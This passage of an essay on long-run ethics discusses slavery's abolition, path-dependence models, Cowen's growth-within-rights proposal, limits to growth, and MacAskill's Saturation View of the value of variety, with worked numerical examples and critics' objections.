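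He also said that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, which is too strong if taken literally. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue had won their freedom by 1793. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, though partly because its ministers expected Britain to do the same. These moves all came within about fifteen years, which suggests a common cause. If there was one, slavery might have ended in some places without the London committee.

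Brown's evidence also covers a shorter period than MacAskill's argument requires. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century. That would have been a catastrophe, but a delay of a hundred years is very different from never abolishing slavery, and the records of the sugar trade cannot show which would have happened.

### Urns and keyboards

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of path dependence. It starts with one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The second draw matches the first with probability 2/3, so the chance of drawing two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, as is the chance of one of each.

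The pattern continues. Writing *k*! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, the probability of drawing exactly *k* reds in *n* draws is the number of possible orders times the probability of each:

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This doesn't depend on *k*, so after 99 draws a run with no reds is exactly as likely as one with fifty. The share of red eventually settles, but at the start every final share is equally likely.

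Adding a single ball to the same urn matters much less later on. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the final share of red will probably lie within about five percentage points of a half. One extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share from 50 to 67 per cent, while one added to a hundred others raises it by only half a point.

Competition between technologies can be more extreme than the urn, which can settle on any mixture of colours. In another of Arthur's models, published in 1989, adopters arrive in random order, and half prefer technology A and half prefer B. Suppose that each adopter gets 10 extra units of benefit from their favourite, plus 1 unit for every earlier adopter of whichever technology they choose. At first people follow their tastes. But once one technology is 11 adopters ahead, which takes 121 arrivals on average, even those who prefer the other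 do better by joining the majority. One technology therefore always takes the whole of the later market, and which one is a matter of chance.

In David's account, the QWERTY keyboard persisted because offices bought the machines typists knew and typists learned the layout offices had. He cited a US Navy experiment from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within days. Liebowitz and Margolis later found that the experiment was badly designed and that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than typists who had extra practice on QWERTY. So QWERTY may be a good example of a persistent standard but not of a very harmful one. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found approximately none. He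 pointed out that someone who was going to type for a million years would take the time to set up the best keyboard.

That reasoning works because typists agree on what makes a keyboard better. A planter who believed in slavery would not have abolished it however long he lived, because he did not regard abolition as an improvement. People judge new values by the ones they already hold, so better values don't attract converts the way a faster machine attracts buyers. Everybody in Arthur's model also chooses for themselves, whereas enslaved people, who had the most to gain from abolition, had no vote in Parliament or in the islands' assemblies.

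Slavery's collapse is hard to fit into these models, and it counts against the idea that values simply become harder to change with age. An urn that had been filling with balls of one colour for thousands of years would hardly change, yet slavery went from being normal to being illegal almost everywhere in less than two centuries. In the models, nobody can take balls out of the urn. The rebels of Saint-Domingue did something like that, and so did the British navy when it seized slave ships.

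Force can also undo a moral advance. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it again until 1848. In the 1940s Nazi Germany, a rich industrial country, forced millions of people to work, and it stopped because it lost a war. MacAskill's larger fear is that some future power might impose its values permanently.

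## Tyler Cowen's proposal to pursue growth within fixed rights

In his short book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a society should make itself as rich as it can for as long as it can, except when basic rights are at stake. It should then accept economic losses, as Britain did when it gave up a good deal of national income to end the slave trade. Cowen names his two attachments as sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights in *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay summarising the book.

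Growth alone would be a narrow target. In China, for example, villages lost their medical schemes while farm output soared. Cowen tries to limit such losses by using a broader measure of wealth than GDP and by forbidding ways of increasing it that violate fixed rights.

### What Wealth Plus adds to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. It omits time off, unpaid work at home and clean air, so a government can raise it by making people work longer or letting factories pollute. Cowen's own measure, *Wealth Plus*, starts with GDP and adds leisure, household production and the benefits people get from their environment. He also mentions social indicators that GDP may miss, though he thinks GDP captures many of them indirectly, since healthy people produce more.

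Suppose a government adds five hours to the working week. Each extra hour produces goods worth £20, but workers value the free time they lose at £25 an hour. GDP rises by £100 per worker each week, while Wealth Plus falls by £25.

Growth also has to be sustainable, so a society can't count growth as a success if it uses up what later growth depends on. German foresters who followed Cowen's rule would have had to count the villagers' grazing and firewood, and to worry about the soil. But Wealth Plus is still a single total, so a planner could demolish the abbey church at Cluny if its replacement were worth slightly more. G. A. Cohen objected to such replacements.

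### A percentage point over a century

Cowen cares about growth rates because growth compounds. If income grows at a rate *g* for *t* years, it multiplies by

$$(1+g)^t$$

At 1 per cent a year, income multiplies by 2.7 over a century. At 2 per cent it multiplies by 7.2.

| Annual growth | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
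| 2% | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 52 times |
| 2.1% | 2.8 times | 8.0 times | 64 times |

Cowen's historical example is that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexicans. This is roughly right. Pritchett (1997) puts American growth at 1.7 per cent a year between 1870 and 1960. Taking a point off that rate for 120 years leaves about 31 per cent of the actual final income, and this share hardly changes if the true rate was a little higher. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per person in 1990 at about $23,200 in the United States and $6,100 in Mexico. With slower growth, Americans would have had about $7,100, somewhat more than Mexicans.

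The example assumes that a country which falls behind stays behind. Cowen also points out that South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s, but it later made up much of the lost ground, partly by using technology that other countries had developed. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen told Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, that success does tend to persist, and mentioned a paper suggesting that a region's success in the year 500 helps predict its success today. In his essay, however, he says the book's weakest point is the fear that progress is temporary and that societies fall back to where they were.

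Since most of the benefits of compounding arrive late, Cowen also has to say how much future people count. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 5 per cent, one life today would count for as much as 39 billion lives 500 years from now. Cowen thinks this is absurd. He accepts discounting for a company's cash flows, but thinks people's well-being should count about equally whenever they live.

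### How growth is supposed to settle disputes

Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off. People disagree about how to weigh the gains against the losses, and how to weigh happiness against liberty or knowledge. Cowen looks for a case in which these disagreements don't matter. He thinks life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, and that Denmark today is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930, whatever a person values. If people can agree that the richer society is better, he argues, they can endorse the policies that lead to it.

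Cowen's focus on growth works because a society that does better in every respect is better however its values are weighted. Suppose society A scores 5 for happiness and 2 for knowledge, and society B scores 2 and 5. Ranking them requires deciding which value matters more. Society C scores 8 for both, so it ranks above A and B either way. Cowen believes that several values matter independently, including truth, beauty and justice, and that wealth tends to support them all. For example, richer societies produce more art and give more people access to it, and he thinks people in them treat one another more kindly at work.

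Cowen's argument for growth fails if even one value declines. Growth has harmed small languages and quiet places, and someone who cares enough about either can prefer the poorer society. Cowen admits that he gives little guidance on weighing human interests against nature, and that growth may have harmed animals overall through habitat loss and factory farming.

Disagreements also return when people try to measure Wealth Plus. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Cowen needs everyone to agree on what the term means, but such agreement seems impossible. In the example of the longer working week, someone who values free time at £15 an hour would say Wealth Plus had risen.

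Even people who agree that Denmark is better now than in 1930 may disagree about whether to make a rich country slightly richer. Joshua Kim, a sociologist who replied to Cowen, said that his grandchildren would be much wealthier than he was even under mediocre policies. He was willing to give up some growth for a higher minimum wage and more money for community colleges. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also increases growth. That removes the conflict over education, but there will be others. Cowen's more general defence is that small differences in growth rates produce large differences in wealth over a long enough time.

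The philosopher Agnes Callard objected to the idea that people need a common measure. She criticised a passage of the book where Cowen argues for spending less on the elderly and more on the young, partly because a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends. Callard replied that one person can't replace another the way one house can. Cowen said that nobody could rank societies or make policy without comparing lives, and she answered with an example from her teaching. She will discuss a student's one-page outline but won't read a draft. She set that limit by asking what she owed each student, without comparing the value of their minds, and she thinks a government could decide how much medical care to provide in the same way. If she is right, people can settle disputes without a common measure, and Cowen needs a further reason to prefer growth.

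### Rights as a placeholder

Cowen says very little about which rights people have. He gives the example that nobody may torture and kill babies to increase growth, and he calls rights a "placeholder" in his argument. He also leaves open whether they include a right to be helped. If rights forbid only atrocities, nearly every other choice will depend on growth, but if they include a right to decent medical care, a poor country may have to spend much of its income on that first. Strange Loop Canon's *Book Review* adds that rights may expand until they slow growth.

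Whoever writes the list of rights therefore commits a society to certain values, and keeping the list fixed protects their mistakes as well as their insights. The British parliament of 1780 would probably have included a planter's right to his property and left out the freedom of the people he owned. Britain abolished slavery because later campaigners changed many people's minds about whose rights counted.

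Cowen tries to reconcile rights with his case for growth, since almost any violation might seem worthwhile if growth benefits billions of future people. He discussed the Chinese government's detention of up to a million people in the country's north-west, which some officials defended as good for stability and growth. Cowen compared the promised benefits to a very uncertain lottery ticket, and said it is easier to respect people's rights when the benefits are so doubtful. Wiblin objected that the effects of respecting rights are equally uncertain, so the uncertainty doesn't favour either side. Cowen more or less accepted this, saying that no argument about consequences could rescue rights and that people were "just stuck" with not violating them. His respect for rights is therefore a separate moral commitment, which he would have to keep even if a violation did increase growth.

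### Aschenbrenner and the test of time

In *Burkean Longtermism*, the German-born writer Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a similar programme with a different foundation. Longtermists think improving the distant future should be a very high priority. Aschenbrenner shares their concern but distrusts most of their plans. He starts from Burke's idea of a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and from his great-grandmother, who lived through the firebombing of Dresden and told him about the hunger that followed the war. He wants people to care about the future as something they will hand on to their own descendants, and to respect what they have inherited.

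Aschenbrenner thinks many of today's most fervent beliefs will turn out to be wrong, as many earlier ones did. He points out that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have concluded that it was best to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. So he is sceptical of radical schemes for steering the far future, and prefers to rely on experiment, competition and other ways of correcting errors. He would support forces that have done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guard against old dangers such as war, plague and tyranny.

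He calls Cowen's attachment to growth and rights perhaps the standard example of this outlook, and they agree on a lot. Cowen also thinks people should hold their policy views modestly. He writes that economists know more about what damages growth than about what increases it, and that the best available idea for raising it might have only a 2 per cent chance of being right, compared with 1 per cent for each rival. He recommends good institutions because they are likely to help in many different futures, and he thinks ordinary morality, which values hard work, saving and loyalty to family, already comes close to what growth requires.

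But Aschenbrenner would worry less about whether growth is 2 or 2.1 per cent than about whether it continues, since stagnation has arguably been normal for most of history. Suppose a country can either raise its growth rate from 2 to 2.1 per cent or remove a 5 per cent risk of having no growth for the next century. If only income matters, it should choose faster growth, which gives a final income of 7.6 times the present one, averaged across the possible outcomes, compared with 7.2. But an extra £1,000 usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, the two choices are almost equally good, with each giving about 2.85 doublings on average. On that assumption, a country facing a larger risk of stagnation should choose to remove it, as Aschenbrenner's view suggests.

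He also cares more than Cowen about preserving different ways of life. He worries that the world's cultures are becoming too alike, and he admires American religious liberty because it lets groups live in "parallel societies" and try something different. Cowen tells people to treat growth as a rule and not to deviate from it. If growth makes societies more alike, the two will disagree about whether to slow it down.

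Growth, Aschenbrenner's favourite example, does poorly on his own test of time. Sustained growth of a few per cent a year has lasted only a couple of centuries, whereas slavery lasted for thousands of years, so a practice's age can't justify it. Growth has a much better case because people can see how it improved health, education and comfort, but that evidence comes from one unusual period.

### The limit on long-run growth

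The period of growth also has to end. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky expects growth to slow down, to speed up enormously and then hit its limits, or to end in a catastrophe.

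In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky answers the obvious objection that people can create more value without using more material, for example by writing better songs. Another 1,200 years of 2 per cent growth would make the economy about 20 billion times larger. Even if every atom already supported a person having a perfect year, each of those years would have to become 20 billion times better. He grants that this is conceivable, but it is hard to believe.

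Although the limit is too distant to affect the next budget, it matters to Cowen's argument because he asks people to count the distant future fully. Suppose income can rise to 1,000 times its present level and no further. At 2 per cent growth people reach that ceiling in about 350 years, and at 1 per cent in about 700. If civilisation lasts for 10,000 years, the faster-growing society is richer only for the first 700. A catastrophe that ended civilisation in year 400 would do far more harm than slow growth. For this reason, Wiblin asked Cowen why he emphasised the growth rate rather than civilisation's survival.

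Cowen answers in part that his formula always included sustainability. Early drafts of the book said much more about threats to human survival, but he cut that material because other writers had covered it. He also thinks the world will end before people reach any ceiling, probably through war with cheap and powerful weapons, and he doubts that humans will ever leave the galaxy. But too much pessimism would undermine his case. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) had already pointed out that if the world were going to end tomorrow, there would be little point in maximising growth, and people might as well throw a party. His argument needs a future long enough for growth to compound but short enough that people don't spend most of it at the ceiling.

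### Growth when weapons get cheaper

Growth could also become more dangerous. Wiblin worries that technology is improving faster than the institutions that control it. A richer society in 1800 could build more mills and ships, but a richer one today can also build nuclear weapons, and later ones may be able to build something as destructive for much less money. Cowen shares the fear of cheap destructive weapons. He thinks better batteries will do more good than harm, but worries that one could power an energy weapon that a person could carry.

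He replies that growth has usually made free societies safer. Poor countries can't easily defend themselves or recover from a drought, and he fears that many free countries would collapse or be conquered if the United States stopped growing. He also thinks better management and institutions now contribute more to world growth than new technology. When Wiblin asked about the Soviet Union's rapid growth under Stalin, Cowen said it should have worried people at the time but was clearly a huge benefit on balance, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. That growth also gave Stalin the means to build nuclear weapons. His government achieved the growth by using forced labour and seizing peasants' grain, which Cowen's rights would surely forbid.

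Eli Dourado, another of Cowen's respondents, shows why calculating average growth isn't enough. He imagines an action with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilisation. On average, it increases wealth by 50 per cent. Taking the same gamble ten times would, on average, multiply wealth by about 58, but the society would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving. Dourado expects Cowen to refuse. But refusing every gamble with any chance of disaster would make growth nearly impossible, so Dourado asks how averse to risk a society should be. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful that progress will overcome such threats, though he too ranks pandemics and weapons of mass destruction high among them.

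Cowen supposed, for the sake of argument, that a rural, unambitious society like that of Tolkien's hobbits would save the world from nuclear war. He still wouldn't recommend it, because nobody knows how to create such a society without brutal totalitarian rule, and the attempt might make nuclear war more likely. He would rather make warning systems and weapons safer. This is a good argument against stopping growth by force, but it gives a government no reason to choose 4 per cent growth over 2 per cent if the faster path is also more dangerous.

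## A future of one best life repeated, and the value of variety

Cowen could recommend growth to people with very different values because, in cases such as Denmark since 1930, most of what they valued improved together. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that such agreement fails at the extremes. Moral theories with the same implications in ordinary life can imply radically different futures when someone has the power to carry them out in full.

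### Where moral theories part

Alexander starts from the fact that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains that when arm strength is plotted against grip strength for a large group, the points fill a tilted ellipse. The ellipse has rounded ends, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest one.

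Suppose the correlation between arm strength and grip strength is 0.9, and the strongest people lie on an ellipse that reaches 3 standard deviations above average on each measure. The person with the strongest arm scores 3 for arm strength and 2.7 for grip, while the person with the strongest grip scores 2.7 for arm strength and 3 for grip. An all-rounder at the tip of the ellipse scores about 2.92 on both and wins neither contest. Lewis adds that the effect appears only if the group is fairly large and the correlation is not too close to perfect.

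Alexander thinks the word "happiness" has the same problem. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Everybody agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But two people who learned the word from cases like these may disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans, and the easy cases cannot show which of them is right.

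People also learn morality from easy cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and those who live by strict rules all condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity. But Alexander thinks that following utilitarianism to its extreme would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following religion to its extreme would mean spending all one's time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

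Alexander admits that the comparison with arms and grips is imperfect. The man with the strongest arm still has a very good grip, but a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable, not second best. Alexander prefers a comparison with the San Francisco Bay Area's railway map, where red-line and green-line trains share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then end up on opposite sides of the map. Most people have spent their lives on the shared route, where they never had to choose between the lines, so either destination would feel wrong to them.

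If he is right, a theory's success in ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well it will do in extreme ones, because its rivals succeed in ordinary cases too. One of his readers concluded that people should keep to situations where most moral theories agree. Another replied that this is good advice for almost everyone now alive, since nobody has the power to remake the world, but becomes a problem in imagined cases where somebody does.

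### A future without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing, in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). The mind would find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach. MacAskill quotes the passage in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*.

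Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value can ruin everything, even if the rest of the list is perfect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods supports a similar conclusion under certain conditions. Some critics reply that any intelligent agent would need something like boredom, since an agent that keeps repeating itself never learns to do science or build spaceships. But the need to learn gives an agent a reason to explore only until it has found the best experience. After that, exploring wastes resources that could go into repeating it.

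Yudkowsky's example depends on the mind's designers making the mistake of leaving out boredom. MacAskill, working with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues that people could reach much the same future by following well-known moral theories correctly.

### From two principles to a monoculture

A *population axiology* is a theory of which populations are better than others. The best-known example is the total view, on which a population is better if it contains more total wellbeing. In Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (April 2026), MacAskill asks readers to compare two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everybody has a very good life, and the lives differ enormously in body, personality, interests and achievements. In Homogeneity, everybody is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks most people will feel that Variety is better.

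He then shows that nearly every prominent population axiology ranks them the other way, because it includes two principles:

- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains just three people, a musician with welfare 8, a gardener with 9 and a mathematician with 10. In a second world, the same three people live the same kinds of lives, but all three have welfare 10. By Pareto, this world is better than Variety. Homogeneity contains three copies of the mathematician, each with welfare 10. It has the same welfare levels as the second world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

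The conclusion depends mainly on Anonymity. Anyone who accepts Anonymity accepts that, once we know how well off people are, it makes no difference what their lives are like. People who care about average welfare also have to accept the conclusion, since the average rises from 9 to 10. So do egalitarians, because everybody in Homogeneity is equally well off.

Nobody has yet faced this choice. Governments that tried to make people alike mostly made them worse off, so anyone who cared about welfare already had a reason to object. MacAskill expects that to change if people can create digital minds. They could then search for the design that yields the most welfare from a given amount of energy, and copy it perfectly as often as they liked. If the best design yields 10 units of welfare per unit of energy and another yields 9.99, a society with a million units of energy could use half on each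 and produce 9,995,000 units of welfare, or use it all on the best and produce 10 million. On the total view, it should never create the other kind of mind. Such a future is a *monoculture*, consisting almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience. In Forethought's summary of the draft, MacAskill compares it to a song with only one note.

One reader of MacAskill's responses suggested that relationships may be part of a good life, and that nobody could have as good a relationship with a clone of himself. If so, the best future would consist of copies of a whole community, or of an improved Earth, which the reader found much less disturbing than endless copies of one person. Each copy would be richer, but a society would still have no reason to create a second kind, because it would choose the most efficient Earth and repeat it.

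### Does variety matter in itself?

People might dislike Homogeneity for reasons other than the value of variety itself. In ordinary life, variety helps people learn, keeps them from getting bored, and is a sensible hedge when nobody knows which lives are best. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *The Saturation View* thought that readers were counting these benefits twice, because the welfare levels in the example already include the effects of any boredom. If the copies have welfare 10, they are not bored. On this account, people fail to imagine the case as described.

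MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful, but he doesn't think its usefulness explains the whole intuition. He asks readers to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that they would give up years of ordinary happiness to have it. If another moment is very slightly better, a society that maximises total welfare will repeat the better one forever and nobody will ever experience the first, which he feels as a tremendous loss.

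MacAskill also appeals to choices within a single life. Someone with an extremely long life could repeat the best possible moment endlessly or have many different wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose the variety, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Utilitarians often say that an impartial person should judge a world as if they were going to live every life in it. If that person would want variety within one long life, they should want it across lives too.

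A reader of *The Saturation View: some responses* disagreed, saying that if he could not remember which experiences he had already had, he would choose the better one every time. That is reasonable for someone choosing one moment at a time, but MacAskill asked about planning a whole life, and a person may reject a plan even if he would be content at every moment of it.

MacAskill also argues that many achievements matter most the first time. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than each later replica, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement for the first expedition than for the thousandth. If new copies of a statue add less and less value, perhaps new copies of an experience do too. The commenter who wanted only felt benefits to count could answer that sculptors and explorers inspire other people, while copies of them inspire nobody new. Like the other arguments, this one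 will mostly persuade people who already share the intuition.

### How the Saturation View works

The *Saturation View* is an attempt to turn that intuition into a formula. MacAskill starts with a landscape of *types*, which are kinds of experience (he also considers using whole lives). An experience's type depends on features such as whether it is joyful or calm, how complex it is, and what it is about, but not on how good it is. Similar types lie close together.

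Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own type and to nearby ones, in proportion to its welfare. A *saturation function*, written φ, then turns the intensity at each point into value. Each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and the result never exceeds 1. Bad experiences go through the same process separately, and MacAskill subtracts the result:

$$V=\int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^{+}(s)\big)\,ds-\int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^{-}(s)\big)\,ds$$

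Here *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point *s* in the landscape, and *C*(*s*) is the most value that point can hold. The integrals sum across the landscape. MacAskill assumes that the total of *C* is finite, which limits how good any world can be.

He compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Every good experience sends current to the lamps above its own colour and the colours beside it. The first few experiences make that part of the wheel much brighter, but later ones add little. A society can then brighten the wheel much further only by lighting a part that is still dark.

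The difference from the total view depends on scale. Suppose there are only two kinds of life, contemplative and adventurous, and they are so different that neither adds intensity to the other. A unit of resources produces 1 unit of welfare in a contemplative life and 0.9 in an adventurous one. Let φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

| Resources | Total welfare, all contemplative | Total welfare, equal split | Saturation value, all contemplative | Saturation value, equal split |
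|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0909 | 0.0907 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | just under 1 | just under 2 |

On the total view, a society should make every life contemplative, however many resources it has. On the Saturation View, it should do so only if its resources are tiny. With 1,000 units, splitting them equally among different kinds of life gives 5 per cent less total welfare than making every life contemplative, but on the Saturation View it roughly doubles the value of the world.

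Forethought's draft includes an example that also accounts for similarity. The landscape is a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells contain types of experience that matter a good deal, and the central cell contains experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer cell spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so it covers four cells if it is in a corner and six if it is in the middle of a side.

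Suppose people have red experiences, in a corner, with a total welfare of 8, so each of four cells receives 2. They also have purple experiences, in the middle of an adjoining side, with a welfare of 6. These add 1 to each of six cells, including the four that received welfare from red. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1. With the same φ as before, the six cells are worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Finally, somebody suffers turquoise experiences, in another corner, with a welfare of −4. These spread an intensity of 1 over four cells and subtract 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world is worth 2.

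However many copies a society makes of one type, it can light at most six cells, so a monoculture is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, MacAskill wants a vastly larger landscape, in which each experience lights only a minute part, and he wants saturation to begin very late. One of the functions he suggests stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line until it is halfway to its limit. A second copy of a blissful life would then be worth almost as much as the first, and variety would begin to matter only after people had made an enormous number of near-duplicates.

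MacAskill's Saturation View differs from an idea in "Answer to Job", a story by Scott Alexander in which God explains that two people in exactly the same state of perfect bliss are really one person. If that were true, a copy of a life would add nothing, but changing the colour of an object in the background would make the copy count in full. The best future could then be a vast number of lives that differed only in trivial details. On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a trivially altered one are worth almost the same.

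Valuing variety is also different from valuing what people have inherited. Cohen wanted to keep valuable things that already exist, so his argument gives no reason to object if settlers fill an empty planet with copies of one person. MacAskill would object to the copies, but his formula gives no special weight to keeping an old way of life going. It counts past experiences, so if enough people had already lived in much the same way, a society would do more good by inventing something new, even if the old way of life died out.

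### What the limit on value achieves

MacAskill's limit also helps with two older problems for the total view. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which says that for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. In the nine-cell example, barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so they are worth less than 1 in total however many there are, while a varied world of excellent experiences can be worth almost 9.

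The other problem is fanaticism. On the total view, a tiny chance of enough welfare is better than a guaranteed splendid future. With a limit of 9, no prize is large enough to justify that gamble. Someone guaranteed a world worth 6 should refuse any gamble between a better world and nothing unless the chance of winning is more than two in three.

Critics question whether MacAskill has justified his claim that the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. He assumes that barely good experiences make up only a small part of the range of possible experiences, which a commenter on *The Saturation View* called ad hoc. Mediocre lives might come in just as many varieties as excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to exist in a barely good form. He also acknowledges that he chose some of the theory's structure because it gives the right answers. Philosophers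 often build moral theories this way, but it means that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not independent evidence for his theory.

Another commenter, on a copy of *The Saturation View*, imagined beings whose lives contain extremely complex joys and pains that almost cancel out. Their experiences could all be different, so a large enough population of such lives, each barely worth living, might still be better than a paradise. MacAskill accepts a version of this in the draft. He prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, so the joys in these "rollercoaster" lives can cover as much of the landscape of possible experiences as the joys in any other life. He doesn't find the result repugnant, and is commissioning research into whether other people do.

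There is a strong reason for a theory that values variety to count experiences rather than whole lives. If it counted whole lives, a government would often have to help people with unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even if those with ordinary lives were worse off and the government could help them more. Counting experiences reduces this problem, because even very unusual people have many of the same pleasures as everybody else.

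### Suffering

MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against his view. If suffering has no limit but goodness does, enough very small harms can outweigh everything good. Suppose the best possible world is worth 9, and a barely bad life counts for −0.001. Ten thousand such lives would total −10, so a paradise that also contained them would be worse than an empty universe. Fanaticism also returns, because people would have to accept a guaranteed and enormous amount of suffering to avoid a minute chance of a larger amount, even if the alternative was almost certain to be blissful.

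MacAskill therefore prefers to let suffering saturate too. But once a world contains a great deal of one kind of suffering, more of it counts for almost nothing. With the simple function φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), the first 999 units of some torment lower a world's value by 0.999, and another 1,000 units lower it by only 0.0005. A single faintly pleasant experience of a new kind, with a welfare of 0.001, raises the value by about 0.001. On this view, someone who could add both the extra torment and the new experience, or neither, should add both, even though this would double the torment for a trivial pleasure. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. A commenter on *The Saturation View* pointed out that torture is just as bad for its victims when other people have already suffered something similar.

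Forethought's draft replies that cheap suffering would arise only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical victims, provided that saturation begins late enough. It adds that anyone who puts a limit on how bad a world can be, and chooses by expected value, faces a similar problem. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. He can do nothing, or press a button that creates one mildly pleasant life if the universe is empty and a trillion terrible ones if it is full. If the full universe is already close to the limit, the trillion lives hardly count, so on this view he should press the button. MacAskill concludes that people must accept fanaticism, cheap suffering or some other way of making decisions under uncertainty. He may be right that every option has a serious drawback, but a person who finds cheap suffering worse than fanaticism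 has little reason to give up the total view for MacAskill's.

It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture with one in which everyone suffers the same, very slightly worse torture. He weakly feels that the varied hell is worse, but some readers found that implausible. He has since suggested treating all suffering as a single type, so that a variety of tortures would be no worse than the same amount of one. This would not solve the problem that additional suffering can count for very little. If badness still had a limit, the problem would arise more often, because every new torment would count as more of the same.

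### Lives on distant planets

On the Saturation View, the value of creating a life depends on which other lives exist, even if they are too far away to affect it. If aliens in another galaxy have already had trillions of very similar experiences, a new life on Earth is worth less. Nobody can check whether aliens have had such experiences, and it seems odd for parents or governments to worry about it.

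MacAskill answers that anyone who values variety has to accept some such dependence, since a life can be different only from other lives. He also expects it to matter rarely, because each experience covers such a small part of the landscape that humans and aliens probably don't overlap much. Where two populations don't overlap, their total value is the sum of their separate values.

An infinite universe is harder to deal with. If it is varied enough, every possible experience has already happened infinitely often, so nothing anybody does can make the world better. MacAskill's preferred reply uses hyperreal numbers, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. A new good experience would then add an infinitesimal amount of value, enough to break a tie. Advocates of the total view have trouble with infinite worlds too, but they can say that one more happy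 life adds welfare without knowing what distant aliens are like.

### Whether anyone benefits

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In the three-person example, two people would fall from welfare 10, one to 8 and the other to 9. The universe would be more varied, but by assumption nobody benefits from that.

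In his responses, MacAskill grants that variety is valuable as a feature of the whole world, whether or not it benefits any individual. He points out that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or wild nature beyond what they do for somebody's welfare. He then returns to the person who chooses a long life of varied experiences. That person gives up the best moment many times, and might complain each time that they could have been happier. MacAskill thinks the complaint is misguided, because the life as a whole is richer.

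The first reply will satisfy people who already value things besides welfare, but Thornley can accept that welfare is all that counts. The second relies on a doubtful comparison, because someone who chooses a varied life gets to live all of it, whereas nobody lives all the lives in Variety. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps "we are all living one life". Many people would reject this claim, and accepting it would remove the usual objection to sacrificing one person for another.

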